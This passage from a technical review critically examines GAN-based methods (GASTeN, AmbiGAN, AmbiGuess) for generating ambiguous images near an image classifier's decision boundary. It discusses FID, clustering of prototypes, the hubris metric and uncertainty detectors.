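On this estimate, reducing the sample from 10,000 images to 2,620 adds about 1.3 points, more than a third of the rise from 5.84 to 9.21. Reducing it from 15,000 to 2,100 adds about 2 points. To add 250 points, the filter would have to leave only about 20 images, too few for the $1/n$ rule to be reliable. Sample size therefore explains almost none of a 250-point rise for a set of typical size.

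However, the averages may hide atypical sets. With a mean of 2,100, several of the 15 sets probably had fewer than 2,048 images, and some may have been nearly empty. A few such sets with very high FIDs could raise the average considerably. Computing the FID of a random subset of the unfiltered images, equal in size to the filtered set, would measure the effect of set size directly. Any remaining difference between the two sets' FIDs would come from the images' scores. Neither study reports this control.

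If most of the sets were reasonably large, a rise of 250 points means that the boundary images hardly resembled digits or clothes, and noise is the most likely explanation. Gomes and colleagues mention such a case, in which the generator for their least accurate classifier, a one-filter network separating fives from threes, produced images that were realistic overall but unrealistic near the boundary. For the same pair and a classifier of the same size and architecture, Teixeira and colleagues measured an FID of 9.21.

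Gomes and colleagues used the classifier term for ten epochs with $\alpha = 25$, while Teixeira and colleagues trained for 40 epochs with $\alpha = 20$. De Jong's runs took about ten epochs to settle after the classifier term was added, so some generators stopped at ten epochs may still have been reaching the boundary through noise. This is a guess, and differences in the FID software could also contribute. Either way, the 250-point rise seems specific to those generators, and boundary images in general need not be so unrealistic.

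### Does $\sigma^2$ set the spread of the scores?

Although the Gaussian loss contains no target for the spread of the scores, its balance with the GAN loss could still produce the spread that Teixeira and colleagues describe. The ideal model shows when it would. Replacing the confusion distance with the Gaussian loss gives

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\,(C(x)-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

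With $\alpha = 1$, the second factor is a bell curve in the score with variance $\sigma^2$. If the real images had evenly spread scores around 0.5, the generated scores would follow that bell curve, and the description would be correct. For other values of $\alpha$, the variance would be $\sigma^2/\alpha$.

The three Gaussian generators in the table all used $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.005$, a standard deviation of 0.07. If the scores had followed that Gaussian, 84% would have been within 0.1 of the centre. The measured shares were 66%, 55% and 51%, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.10, 0.13 and 0.15. The scores were therefore up to twice as spread out as intended, and the spread depended on the classifier.

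The confusion distance has no variance setting, but it gave similar shares of 68%, 48% and 46%. With the Gaussian loss, all three of the lowest ACDs came from the smaller variance and the largest $\alpha$, which together give the classifier term the most weight.

In the AmbiGAN experiments, by contrast, the ACD was lower than the target variance implies. The best runs of Teixeira and colleagues used $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, a standard deviation of 0.32. Scores with that spread, cut off at 0 and 1, would have an ACD of about 0.20, but the measured values were 0.08 for digits, 0.06 for clothing and 0.08 for chest X-rays. These are no higher than the best GASTeNv2 result, although AmbiGAN's variance was 20 times as large.

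An ACD of 0.08 doesn't fit the ideal model, because it requires most of the images to be near the boundary. For digits, $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the loss of a clear digit exceeds that of a boundary image by at most $0.5 \times 0.25/0.2 = 0.625$. The ideal generator would therefore make boundary images at most $e^{0.625} \approx 1.9$ times more common relative to clear ones, which would raise a share of 1% to about 2%.

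AmbiGAN's target is the average output of classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, so its results aren't directly comparable with GASTeNv2's. The average can be near 0.5 because the classifiers disagree, so more real digits may fall near its boundary than near a single classifier's. But this would explain the result only if the average were near 0.5 for a large share of ordinary eights and nines, which seems unlikely when the individual networks mostly recognise these digits. It is more likely that the discriminator did little to stop the generator from making too many boundary images. A discriminator can't easily reject a plausible digit halfway between eight and nine unless it has learned how rare such digits are.

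## What the images show about the decision boundary

A folder of 2,000 boundary images is of little use until someone works out what the images have in common. Looking through them all is slow, and people tend to remember the striking ones. Gomes and colleagues automatically sort the images into groups and pick one from each, so a person has only a handful to inspect.

### From thousands of images to a handful

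Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Generate images with GASTeN and keep those that score between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Run each remaining image through the classifier and record the outputs of its penultimate layer. The last layer computes the score from these numbers, called features.
3. Shorten each list of features to between 10 and 60 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep images with similar features close together.
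4. Group the images with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds and assigns each image to the cloud most likely to have produced it. The number of clouds can range from 3 to 15.
5. From each cluster, take the medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others. This image is the cluster's prototype.
6. Use GradientSHAP to estimate how much each pixel of the prototype raised or lowered the score.

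A cluster's medoid is one of the generated images, so it avoids the blur that would come from averaging the cluster. Features work better than pixels for grouping because a seven shifted by a few pixels shares few white pixels with the original but can have similar features.

Filtering by score leaves the images that reach the clustering step nearly equal on the one combination of features that determines the score. In a two-class network, the last layer computes the raw output $a = w\cdot h + b$ from the features $h$, with fixed weights $w$. Scores between 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to raw outputs between −0.41 and 0.41, while a digit that scores 0.99 has a raw output of 4.6.

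The clusters must differ in features that have little effect on the classifier's score, or in features whose effects cancel out. Differences of the first kind may be only slant or stroke thickness, which vary among all handwritten digits. An auditor wants the second kind, because it reveals several ways of confusing the classifier. Clustering ordinary test digits in the same way would help distinguish the two kinds, but Gomes and colleagues don't report this comparison.

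### How distinct the clusters are

They ran the pipeline on sevens and ones, eights and zeros, fives and threes, dresses and tops, and sneakers and sandals, with three sizes of classifier for each pair. To measure the quality of the clusters they used the silhouette score. If $d_{\text{own}}$ is an image's average distance to the rest of its cluster and $d_{\text{next}}$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

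$$\frac{d_{\text{next}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\,d_{\text{next}})}$$

The average is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for clusters that overlap. Across the 15 combinations it ranged from 0.26 to 0.52. At 0.52, an image is about half as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster, and at 0.26 about three-quarters as far. Four-filter classifiers produced both the highest score, on sevens and ones, and the lowest, on fives and threes.

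Gomes and colleagues call this quality modest, and the scores probably overstate it. For each combination, an automatic search tried 25 settings of UMAP and the mixture model to find the highest silhouette score. UMAP can also create clumps that aren't in the original features, especially when it considers few neighbours, and the search covered 5 to 25. The chosen number of clusters tended to be very small or very large, with no discernible pattern, which suggests that the images don't fall into a natural number of groups. At the upper limits of the search, with 15 clusters in 60 dimensions, the mixture model has to estimate about 28,000 parameters from an average of about 2,100 images.

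A simple control would be to run the same search on artificial features with the same mean and covariance as the real ones but no clusters. If the silhouette score still reached 0.4, the same score on the real features would be weak evidence of clusters. Gomes and colleagues list statistical validation of the prototypes as future work.

A high silhouette can also be a symptom of partial mode collapse, because a generator that repeated five images with slight variations would produce five tight clusters. In these experiments, the silhouette tended to be higher when fewer images passed the filter (a correlation of −0.62). Gomes and colleagues suspect that noise in the generated images causes this, but generators that make only a few, similar boundary images would produce the same correlation.

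This matters for the best-scoring case, sevens and ones. Two of Teixeira and colleagues' generators collapsed completely on this pair, with the same architecture and a slightly larger $\alpha$. Gomes and colleagues' prototypes vary in rotation, so their generator did not collapse completely, but it may still have produced only a few kinds of boundary image.

### A missing stroke

Gomes and colleagues chose this case for a closer look because of its silhouette score. They compared the prototypes with a baseline set of images, though they don't report how they selected the baseline. Two of the baseline images were nearly identical and another resembled noise, while the prototypes were more varied. Every prototype lacked part of the seven's upper stroke. They hypothesise that this feature is intrinsic to the classifier's low-confidence region.

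In the GradientSHAP maps, the top elbow and the middle line of the seven counted towards seven, while pixels in the centre of the image mostly counted towards one. The maps also showed uncertainty around the missing part of the stroke. Gomes and colleagues take this as validating their hypothesis that the model has difficulty learning this feature.

The formula behind the maps gives reason for caution. For pixel $i$ of image $x$, GradientSHAP estimates

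$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\right]$$

where $x'$ is a randomly chosen reference image and $t$ a random number between 0 and 1. In words, it moves from a reference image towards $x$ and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. The contributions of all pixels sum to the score of $x$ minus the average score of the references. If the references are an even mix of ones and sevens, both numbers are about 0.5 for a boundary image, so the contributions have to cancel. Such a map will show evidence on both sides whatever the image looks like.

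This method has particular trouble with a missing stroke because the pixels where the stroke would be are black. If the reference is a black image, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero at those pixels, so the missing stroke gets no contribution. When the references are real digits, some have a white stroke there, and the missing stroke can get a nonzero contribution. The maps therefore depend on the choice of references, which the paper doesn't specify.

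GradientSHAP also explains only one image at a time. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) criticizes pixel-level methods in general for this and proposes explaining uncertainty through concepts that apply across a whole dataset.

The missing stroke also has a simpler explanation. The upper stroke is most of what distinguishes a seven from a one, so even a classifier that had learned this feature perfectly should give a digit with half the stroke a score near 0.5. The prototypes are as consistent with this explanation as with a classifier that has difficulty learning the feature.

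### Erasing the stroke from real sevens

This observation can be tested on images the generator did not make, such as the roughly 1,000 sevens in MNIST's test set. If the classifier's scores for sevens depend mainly on the upper stroke, erasing that stroke from its free end, a quarter at a time, should lower the scores towards 0.5. Erasing the same number of white pixels from the bottom of the stem should have much less effect. This control is necessary because any erasure leaves a blunt end that is rare in real handwriting, and that alone might lower the score. Drawing the missing part of the stroke into the boundary images should raise their scores.

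If removing half the stroke lowers the median score from 0.99 to 0.5, but removing as many pixels from the stem lowers it only to 0.97, the classifier depends on the stroke. The curve of score against stroke length shows how much. If the curves for the stroke and the stem are about the same, the missing stroke is probably an artifact of the generator.

*Bayes-TrEx* includes tests of this kind on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. In one scene containing only cylinders and cubes, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was a sphere. A saliency map, another pixel-level explanation, highlighted a small red cylinder, and removing that cylinder lowered the confidence to 0.1%. In another scene, the classifier wrongly detected a cube. Removing the highlighted cylinder left its confidence at 29.0%, so the map had probably highlighted only part of the cause. For photographs,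 *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes software that edits one aspect of an image from a text instruction and measures the change in a classifier's confidence. The editing model may also change other things, so these edits need controls too.

Even a clear result from the erasure test would show that the classifier has difficulty with the stroke only if the classifier were unsure about sevens that people still read without hesitation. In *A Framework for Generating Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) ask this kind of question about ducks and rabbits, using ambiguous images to compare where people and classifiers place the boundary between the two animals.

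### What the generator leaves out

The claim that a missing stroke is intrinsic to the low-confidence region is about the whole region, but the generator can produce images from only a small part of it. With 100 latent numbers, the usual choice for a DCGAN, its images form a set of at most 100 dimensions. That set generally meets the 783-dimensional boundary in a set of at most 99 dimensions. This limit wouldn't matter if the smaller set contained every realistic boundary image, but training doesn't guarantee this.

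Other methods find quite different images on the same kind of boundary. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) introduced DeepDIG, which starts from real images. One network alters an image of class $s$ just enough for the classifier to label it $t$, and a second network alters the result until the label is $s$ again. DeepDIG then repeatedly halves the line between the two altered images until it finds a point where the scores for $s$ and $t$ differ by less than 0.0001.

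On an MNIST classifier, the halving search succeeded for 98.66% of the pairs of altered images made from ones and twos. Karimi and colleagues applied it to all 45 pairs of digits and describe the results as very similar to real digits. When they ran the same search between randomly chosen real images of ones and twos, it succeeded in 79.33% of cases, but the resulting images were overlays of both digits. For clothing, the search between real images produced trousers and a pullover in the same picture.

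How boundary images look depends heavily on how they are found. Adversarial changes can also give a legible seven, with its upper stroke intact, a score of 0.5. So the missing stroke is, at most, a feature of the boundary images that GASTeN tends to make.

The boundary may contain kinds of images that the generator never produces. *Bayes-TrEx* searched for digits that a ten-class network scores equally for two classes. It found examples for 38 of the 45 pairs using a variational autoencoder, but rarely succeeded with a GAN, whose images were far more realistic (an FID of 11.83 against 72.33). Either the search did not work on the GAN, or the classifier is rarely unsure about sharp, realistic digits.

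To decide between these explanations, they trained a second classifier to split its score evenly between two classes for every digit: between zero and one for every zero, between one and two for every one, and so on. With the same GAN, the search succeeded for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the original classifier rarely splits its score this way on realistic digits.

The control shows that the search can work on the GAN. But about a tenth of the GAN's images meet the target for any one pair under the second classifier, while an ordinary classifier may be unsure only in a thin region of the latent space, which is much harder to find. The control also can't reveal ambiguous digits that people write but the GAN has never learned to generate.

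A similar control for GASTeN would use a classifier with a known weakness. For example, labelling half of the sevens that have a bar through the stem as ones in the training data would pull their scores towards 0.5. The researcher could then check whether any prototype has a bar. If none does, a pattern's absence from the prototypes is poor evidence that the classifier handles that pattern well. Training several generators against the same classifier would also help, though generators of the same design may share the same gaps.

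The size of a cluster shows how often the generator produces a pattern, not how common the pattern is among real images. If 60% of the boundary images lack part of a stroke, the proportion among real images with the same scores may be different, because only an ideal generator would match it.

### The shape of the boundary

Boundary images alone do not show whether the boundary between them is nearly flat or folds so that the two classes alternate many times. Karimi and colleagues measure this by drawing a straight line between two boundary images, classifying a series of points along it, and counting how often the label changes from one point to the next. For ones and twos, the label changed at 3.7% of the steps with a convolutional network and 1.8% with a simpler, fully connected one. For trousers and pullovers, the figures were 3.5% and 1.7%.

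In both cases the convolutional network classified more accurately and had the more intricate boundary. Prototypes alone could not have shown this intricacy, which depends on the images in between. One weakness of the measure is that a point halfway between two digits is an overlay of them, and the network's behaviour on overlays may not matter in practice.

Karimi and colleagues also checked whether boundary images are unusual in feature space. They trained a linear classifier on the convolutional network's features for ordinary ones and twos. It labelled 99.18% of test digits correctly but only 39.73% of the boundary images, counting the class that DeepDIG started from as correct. Low accuracy is expected because the network itself can't separate these images. The boundary images also lay in a different region of feature space from real digits, which matters more for clustering. Gomes and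 colleagues cluster features that a network learned from ordinary digits, so those features may describe the boundary images less well.

Two-dimensional maps give a misleading picture of the whole decision boundary. Gomes and colleagues fit a second, two-dimensional UMAP to the test set and find the prototypes more spread out on it than the baseline images. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024) explain why such maps mislead in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*. They study maps that turn every point of a plane back into an image and colour the point by the label the classifier gives that image. These maps show only a slice of the data space, distances on them don't match distances between images, and neighbours on the map may not be neighbours in the data.

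On a map of MNIST, the classifier seemed confident everywhere except along thin borders. But estimates of each image's distance to the nearest real boundary showed whole areas, well inside a single colour, where a small change to an image was enough to flip its label. The spread of the prototypes on a UMAP plot is therefore weak evidence of their variety, and the average distance between them in the original feature space would be better evidence.

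### Model cards and classifiers that may decline

A model card is a standard document that accompanies a trained model and describes its behavior, including its limitations. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that hand-picked GASTeN images could illustrate the decision boundary in a model card. Gomes and colleagues want to use the prototypes to make this semi-automatic, so that users can see which kinds of image are likely to get low-confidence scores. Selecting images by rule is an improvement because a developer choosing by hand can leave out images that make the model look bad.

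A statement such as "scores fall below 0.6 when more than half of the upper stroke is missing", supported by the erasure results, is more useful to a reader of the card than four odd sevens. The card should also include how often such inputs occur, because a page of boundary images alone makes a rare problem look common. In the test sets checked for *Bayes-TrEx*, the classifier gave each of two classes a probability between 40% and 60% for only 12 of 10,000 digits and 162 of 10,000 items of clothing.

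On their later poster, Gomes and colleagues compare two ways of describing the images in words. The first finds subgroups of low-confidence images and describes each in text, which fits easily into a model card but depends on the quality of the vision-language model that writes the descriptions. The second identifies the visual concepts behind the low scores, and they warn that low confidence may come from missing features. The seven's missing stroke is an example. Gomes and colleagues leave open how to characterise the boundary, whether as ambiguity, noise or something else.

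Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, argue that existing methods for describing groups of errors usually produce explanations disconnected from how the model reaches its predictions. They instead use concept bottleneck models, which predict from human-readable concepts. This makes the explanations more trustworthy, but the approach doesn't help someone auditing an ordinary classifier that is already trained.

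The other proposed use is for classifiers that may decline to answer. Gomes and colleagues argue that a good model should refrain from predicting on the prototypes. This is right for some boundary images, but a classifier should still label a legible seven that scores 0.5 as a seven. Researchers have to check separately whether people find an image ambiguous.

If a classifier declines to classify an image whenever its score is between 0.4 and 0.6, testing that rule on GASTeN's images is circular. The filter used the same scores, so the classifier will decline every image that passed. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) makes avoiding this circularity a design goal and generates its test images without any measure of confidence. GASTeN's images are more informative about rules that use other signals, such as disagreement between several networks.

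An earlier medical study, *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022), avoided the circularity by generating its images without the classifier. It used a conditional GAN to create images of tissue intermediate between two types of lung cancer. A classifier's scores for 1,000 of these images were spread evenly between the two types, so many were far from 0.5. The researchers then added intermediate images with random labels to the data. When these made up half the data, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.811. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks one type above the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a known amount of uninformative data let the researchers test whether a threshold on uncertainty could filter it out.

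Boundary images also leave out confident errors, which are often more dangerous than uncertain ones because no rule based on the confidence score will catch them. In one *Bayes-TrEx* experiment, a clothing classifier trained without any images of bags labelled some bags as ankle boots with about 99% confidence. A model card built only from images near 0.5 would omit such errors, and readers might assume the classifier doesn't make them.

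## Images that are ambiguous to one model, to many, or to people

A boundary image from GASTeN is uncertain for one particular classifier, but other classifiers or people may classify it easily. A check on real digits suggests that this is common. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* examined the 300 MNIST test images on which an ordinary classifier's scores were most evenly spread. The researchers found 18 that could reasonably be more than one digit, and thought only a few of those were clearly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were hardly digits, while others were legible digits that the classifier had failed to recognise with confidence.

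Anyone auditing a classifier needs to know whether the images on its decision boundary are truly ambiguous. If they are, the boundary is where it should be. If they are clear digits, the boundary is in the wrong place and the classifier mislabels some clear digits nearby. To find out which is the case, researchers have checked the images with other networks and with people, and have looked at how the images are made.

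### Fifty classifiers in place of one

Teixeira and colleagues call an image universally ambiguous when different classifiers all give it equal scores for the two classes. Their AmbiGAN approximates this by using the mean score of 50 frozen networks in the Gaussian loss. The networks differ in number of layers, number of features and starting weights, and each was trained on its own subset of the training data.

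The idea is sensible because a faint pattern of noise that brings one network's score to 0.5 may have no effect on a network with a different architecture and different training images. The generator should therefore find it harder to rely on such noise. However, each network has very few images to learn from. MNIST has 11,800 training images of eights and nines, so 50 equal slices hold at most 236 each.

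Teixeira and colleagues trained AmbiGAN on nines and eights, on dresses and T-shirts, and on chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal, which they shrank from 640 to 128 pixels a side. With the best settings (an ACD of 0.06 to 0.08), they generated three "companion datasets" of 5,000 images for each pair and compared them with images from the same GAN before they added the ambiguity term. They used FID, a quality score and a diversity score, and higher is better for the last two.

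| Pair | FID before | FID after | Quality before and after | Diversity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine and eight | 3.19 | 17.67 | 0.82, 0.83 | 0.78, 0.79 |
| Dress and T-shirt | 11.77 | 33.96 | 0.74, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Pneumonia and normal | 17.32 | 18.64 | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.87, 0.83 |

They conclude from the small changes in quality and diversity that adding ambiguity does not make the images worse. That may be right despite the higher FID, but the quality score is weak evidence for it. Ambiguous-MNIST, an older dataset of ambiguous digits, also has a quality score of 0.83, and its FID on the same pair is 74.40. Since the score is the same for both sets, it is probably not very sensitive to whatever separates them.

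The X-rays are the exception, because FID hardly changed. Ambiguous chest X-rays may be common, so that generating more of them has little effect. Or the 50 small networks, each trained on few X-rays, may give uncertain predictions even for ordinary ones, in which case the generator could meet its objective without making anything unusual. The networks' scores on real X-rays would help decide between these explanations.

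### A mean of 0.5 from networks that disagree

The loss does not enforce the definition of universal ambiguity. Suppose that 25 of the networks score an image 0.02 and the other 25 score it 0.98. The mean is exactly 0.5, so the loss is at its minimum, although every network is nearly certain of its answer. If $C_i$ is the score from network $i$ and $\bar{C}$ is the mean, then

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}(C_i - 0.5)^2 = (\bar{C}-0.5)^2 + \text{Var}_i(C_i)$$

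The definition requires the left side to be near zero. AmbiGAN's loss contains only the first term on the right, so it doesn't limit the variance between networks. In the example, the first term is 0 and the variance is 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25.

A less extreme case is probably more typical. Suppose the networks' raw outputs for an image follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The mean score is again 0.5, but only about five of the 50 networks would score the image between 0.4 and 0.6, and about 23 would score it below 0.1 or above 0.9. Networks trained on different slices of a small dataset could easily differ this much on an unusual digit.

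The reported ACD doesn't show whether the networks agree, because Teixeira and colleagues calculate it after averaging the scores. The standard deviation of the 50 scores for each image would show this, and the networks already compute those scores. An equally simple change to the loss, averaging the 50 squared errors instead of the 50 scores, would penalise disagreement too, although the generator might then find far fewer realistic images with a low loss.

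Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their 50 networks may not represent all two-class classifiers. That would remain a problem even if all 50 agreed.

### ConvNeXt and ViT on the companion datasets

The companion datasets are meant to test other models for overconfidence. Teixeira and colleagues measured the accuracy of the fine-tuned ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and ViT (a transformer) on the original data, then the ACD of each model's scores on the generated images. They also introduced a measure called hubris, which is 0 for a model that scores every image 0.5 and supposedly reaches 1 for total overconfidence.

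| Images | Model | Accuracy on original data | ACD | Absolute hubris | Relative hubris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine and eight | ConvNeXt | 99.95% | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Nine and eight | ViT | 99.07% | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Dress and T-shirt | ConvNeXt | 98.30% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Dress and T-shirt | ViT | 93.97% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Pneumonia and normal | ConvNeXt | 95.38% | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
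| Pneumonia and normal | ViT | 90.63% | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

ConvNeXt is on average three percentage points more accurate than ViT, but its hubris is about ten points higher. Teixeira and colleagues therefore suggest that ViT may be more reliable where ambiguous inputs matter, such as in medical diagnosis.

That conclusion depends on the images being evenly ambiguous, and the only evidence that they are is the mean score of 50 much weaker networks. ConvNeXt's accuracy corresponds to one error on MNIST's roughly 2,000 test images of eights and nines, and ViT's to about 18. A network this accurate may give a confident score because it detects a detail that the small networks miss. If people would call an image a nine 95% of the time, a score of 0.95 is exactly right, yet it counts as a serious fault under the hubris measure.

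I think the results show that ConvNeXt gives extreme scores to almost everything, since an ACD of 0.48 or 0.49 leaves little room for uncertain scores. Some of the X-rays and dresses are surely hard to classify, and a model with 95% accuracy on real X-rays should not be this certain about nearly all the generated ones. But the extreme scores could be due to the scale of ConvNeXt's raw outputs. Dividing those outputs by a constant would make the model less confident without changing a single label, so the difference from ViT may be due more to how each model was fine-tuned than to its architecture. The table lacks scores on ordinary test images, which would show whether either model becomes less certain when images are more ambiguous.

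### Why hubris stops at 0.97

The formula for hubris is

$$\text{Hubris} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\text{KL}(\hat{y}\,\|\,\text{Ref})}{\text{KL}(U\,\|\,\text{Ref})}\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, $U$ is a uniform distribution of scores between 0 and 1, and Ref is a distribution with all its probability at exactly 0.5. Taken literally, this does not work. A KL divergence is infinite whenever its first distribution puts probability where the second has none. The uniform distribution does this almost everywhere, so the denominator is infinite, and so is the numerator for any model whose scores aren't all exactly 0.5.

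The formula does make sense if each score stands for a distribution over two outcomes. A score of $s$ then means probability $s$ for nine and $1-s$ for eight, and the reference gives each a half:

$$\text{KL}(s\,\|\,\tfrac12) = \ln 2 + s\ln s + (1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

Averaging this over evenly spread scores gives the denominator, $\ln 2 - \tfrac12 \approx 0.193$. The numerator is the same quantity averaged over the model's actual scores. It is largest when every score is 0 or 1, where it equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Hubris therefore cannot exceed

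$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 2 - \tfrac12}\right) \approx 0.97$$

which is the value reported for ConvNeXt on digits and X-rays. This calculation is a reconstruction from the printed formula, not something that Teixeira and colleagues give, but their other results support it. For any ACD, the two-outcome reading allows only a limited range of hubris. An ACD of 0.39 allows 0.83 to 0.94, for example, and ViT's value is 0.89. All eight reported values, including the two for Ambiguous-MNIST, are within their ranges after rounding.

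If this reading is correct, ConvNeXt's hubris is as high as the measure goes, and the scale is badly compressed near the top:

| Score given to every image | Hubris |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.97 |

Scoring every image 0.99 implies one error in a hundred cases, while scoring them all 1 implies none. This is a large difference in a hospital, but hubris changes by only 0.01. The meaning of a ten-point gap between two models also depends on where it falls on the scale. Since hubris depends only on how far the scores are from 0.5, it adds rather little to ACD, which is easier to interpret.

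Relative hubris replaces 0.5 with the mean score from a second group of small classifiers that had no part in training the GAN. Relative and absolute hubris would be equal if this group also scored every image 0.5, but relative hubris is lower in all six cases. For ConvNeXt on digits, the drop from 0.97 to 0.91 would occur if the second group gave an average of about 0.6 to whichever digit ConvNeXt predicted. This slight agreement with ConvNeXt's confident predictions would be expected if ConvNeXt were detecting a real feature of the image more clearly than the small classifiers do. The same drop could occur if the second group's scores were typically near 0.24 or 0.76, unrelated to ConvNeXt's prediction, but then the images would not be ambiguous even to small classifiers. Both explanations assume that the two-outcome reading also applies to relative hubris.

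### Ambiguous digits made without a classifier

AmbiGuess generates images without using the target classifier. In *mnist ambiguous*, Weiss, Gómez and Tonella (2022) describe the images as resembling several of the dataset's classes, but not all of them. The method uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image to a few numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them.

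The autoencoder trains on one pair of digits at a time, such as threes and eights, and compresses each image to a point in a plane. A discriminator pushes the encoder to place the threes around one point, such as $(-3, 0)$, and the eights around another, such as $(3, 0)$, leaving a gap between them. Points in the gap decode to digits that mix features of both. Training uses only two digits at a time because, with all ten in one plane, the path from zero to seven might pass through the fours.

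The discriminator also supplies the labels. It estimates how typical a point is of each class, and scaling the two estimates to add up to 1 gives a label such as 55% three and 45% eight. To choose points, the method divides the gap into a grid, discards cells where the label is too one-sided, and samples more often from cells where a small step changes the image a lot. This last rule is meant to add variety, because large areas of the plane can decode to nearly the same picture. In the test images, the two probabilities differ by at most 25 percentage points, so the less likely digit has at least 37.5%.

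Mukhoti and colleagues used a simpler process to make Ambiguous-MNIST, which they released in 2021. They generated many digits with a variational autoencoder, then used two measures of uncertainty to select the ambiguous ones. According to *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images have a label for only one digit.

The AmbiGuess researchers trained four kinds of classifier on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits and used them to compare the two datasets. For images that are perfectly ambiguous between two classes, a classifier's top label should be right about half the time, and one of its top two labels should be right nearly always.

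| Test images | Training images | Top label correct | Correct label in top two | Top two match the intended pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess digits | Mixed | 53% | 98% | 95% |
| AmbiGuess digits | Ordinary only | 42% | 64% | 32% |
| AmbiGuess clothing | Mixed | 51% | 94% | 87% |
| AmbiGuess clothing | Ordinary only | 32% | 49% | 14% |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Mixed | 72% | 91% | – |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Ordinary only | 65% | 85% | – |

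The researchers rely on the mixed training because it makes the test images familiar to the classifier, which should leave ambiguity as the main source of uncertainty. On that basis, AmbiGuess clearly does better than Ambiguous-MNIST. But a classifier trained on AmbiGuess images has also learned their labels, so it could classify an odd smudge as "three or eight" because similar smudges were labelled that way in training, even if a person would see neither digit.

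The classifiers trained only on ordinary digits gave the intended pair as their top two labels for just 32% of the digits. This is partly because their training included no ambiguous images. Still, the gap between 32% and 95% means that the higher figure isn't evidence of what people would see.

The researchers also treat the higher entropy of the classifiers' scores on AmbiGuess as an advantage. It averages 1.22, against 0.88 for Ambiguous-MNIST. An even split between two digits has an entropy of 1 in bits, or 0.69 in natural units. Since 1.22 is above both, the classifiers must be giving some probability to other digits as well, and more entropy is not better once it exceeds that of an even split.

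The researchers looked through 300 random images from each set themselves. Most of the digits seemed reasonable, with a few failures, such as a plain zero with a barely visible slanted line that was enough for the label to include "one". The clothing looked less natural, often an overlay of two items, because most pairs of classes have no realistic garment between them. They left a proper study with human judges to future work.

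### Which detectors catch which images

AmbiGuess is mainly used to test detectors that warn when a classifier's answer may be unreliable. The researchers compared 16 of them on ambiguous images, adversarial examples, images corrupted by changes such as noise or distortion, and invalid images, such as a shoe given to a digit classifier. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind from ordinary images, first for digits and then for clothing. The ensemble consists of 20 networks.

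| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network's scores | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| Entropy of the ensemble's mean scores | 0.97, 0.89 | – | 0.83, 0.77 | 0.84, 0.66 |
| Disagreement within the ensemble | 0.84, 0.57 | – | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.88, 0.70 |
| Distance from training images in feature space | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 |
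| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 |

Detectors based on the classifier's scores are best at finding ambiguity and worse at everything else. Detectors that measure how unusual an image is are mostly worst at finding ambiguity and better at everything else, though the autoencoder trained on clothing failed to distinguish digits from clothing. The researchers recommend using several detectors together.

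The distance detector's AUROC of 0.31 is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it tended to rate ambiguous images as more typical than real ones. Another detector of the same family scored only 0.17. The training set included AmbiGuess images, so the ambiguous images were bound to resemble the training data. They may even have scored as more typical than real digits because autoencoders tend to smooth away the irregularities of handwriting. Ambiguous digits written by people might be easier for such a detector to flag.

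The two rows for ensembles are the most useful for AmbiGAN. Disagreement is the entropy of the mean scores minus the average entropy of the individual scores. It is zero if all the networks score an image 0.5. In the earlier example, with half the networks at 0.02 and half at 0.98, it is $0.69 - 0.10 = 0.59$. On ambiguous clothing, the entropy of the mean had an AUROC of 0.89, but disagreement had only 0.57. So networks that have learned about ambiguous images mostly agree that an image is ambiguous, and strong disagreement is a better sign of corrupted or invalid input. If the images in a companion dataset split the 50 networks, they may therefore be corrupted or invalid rather than ambiguous.

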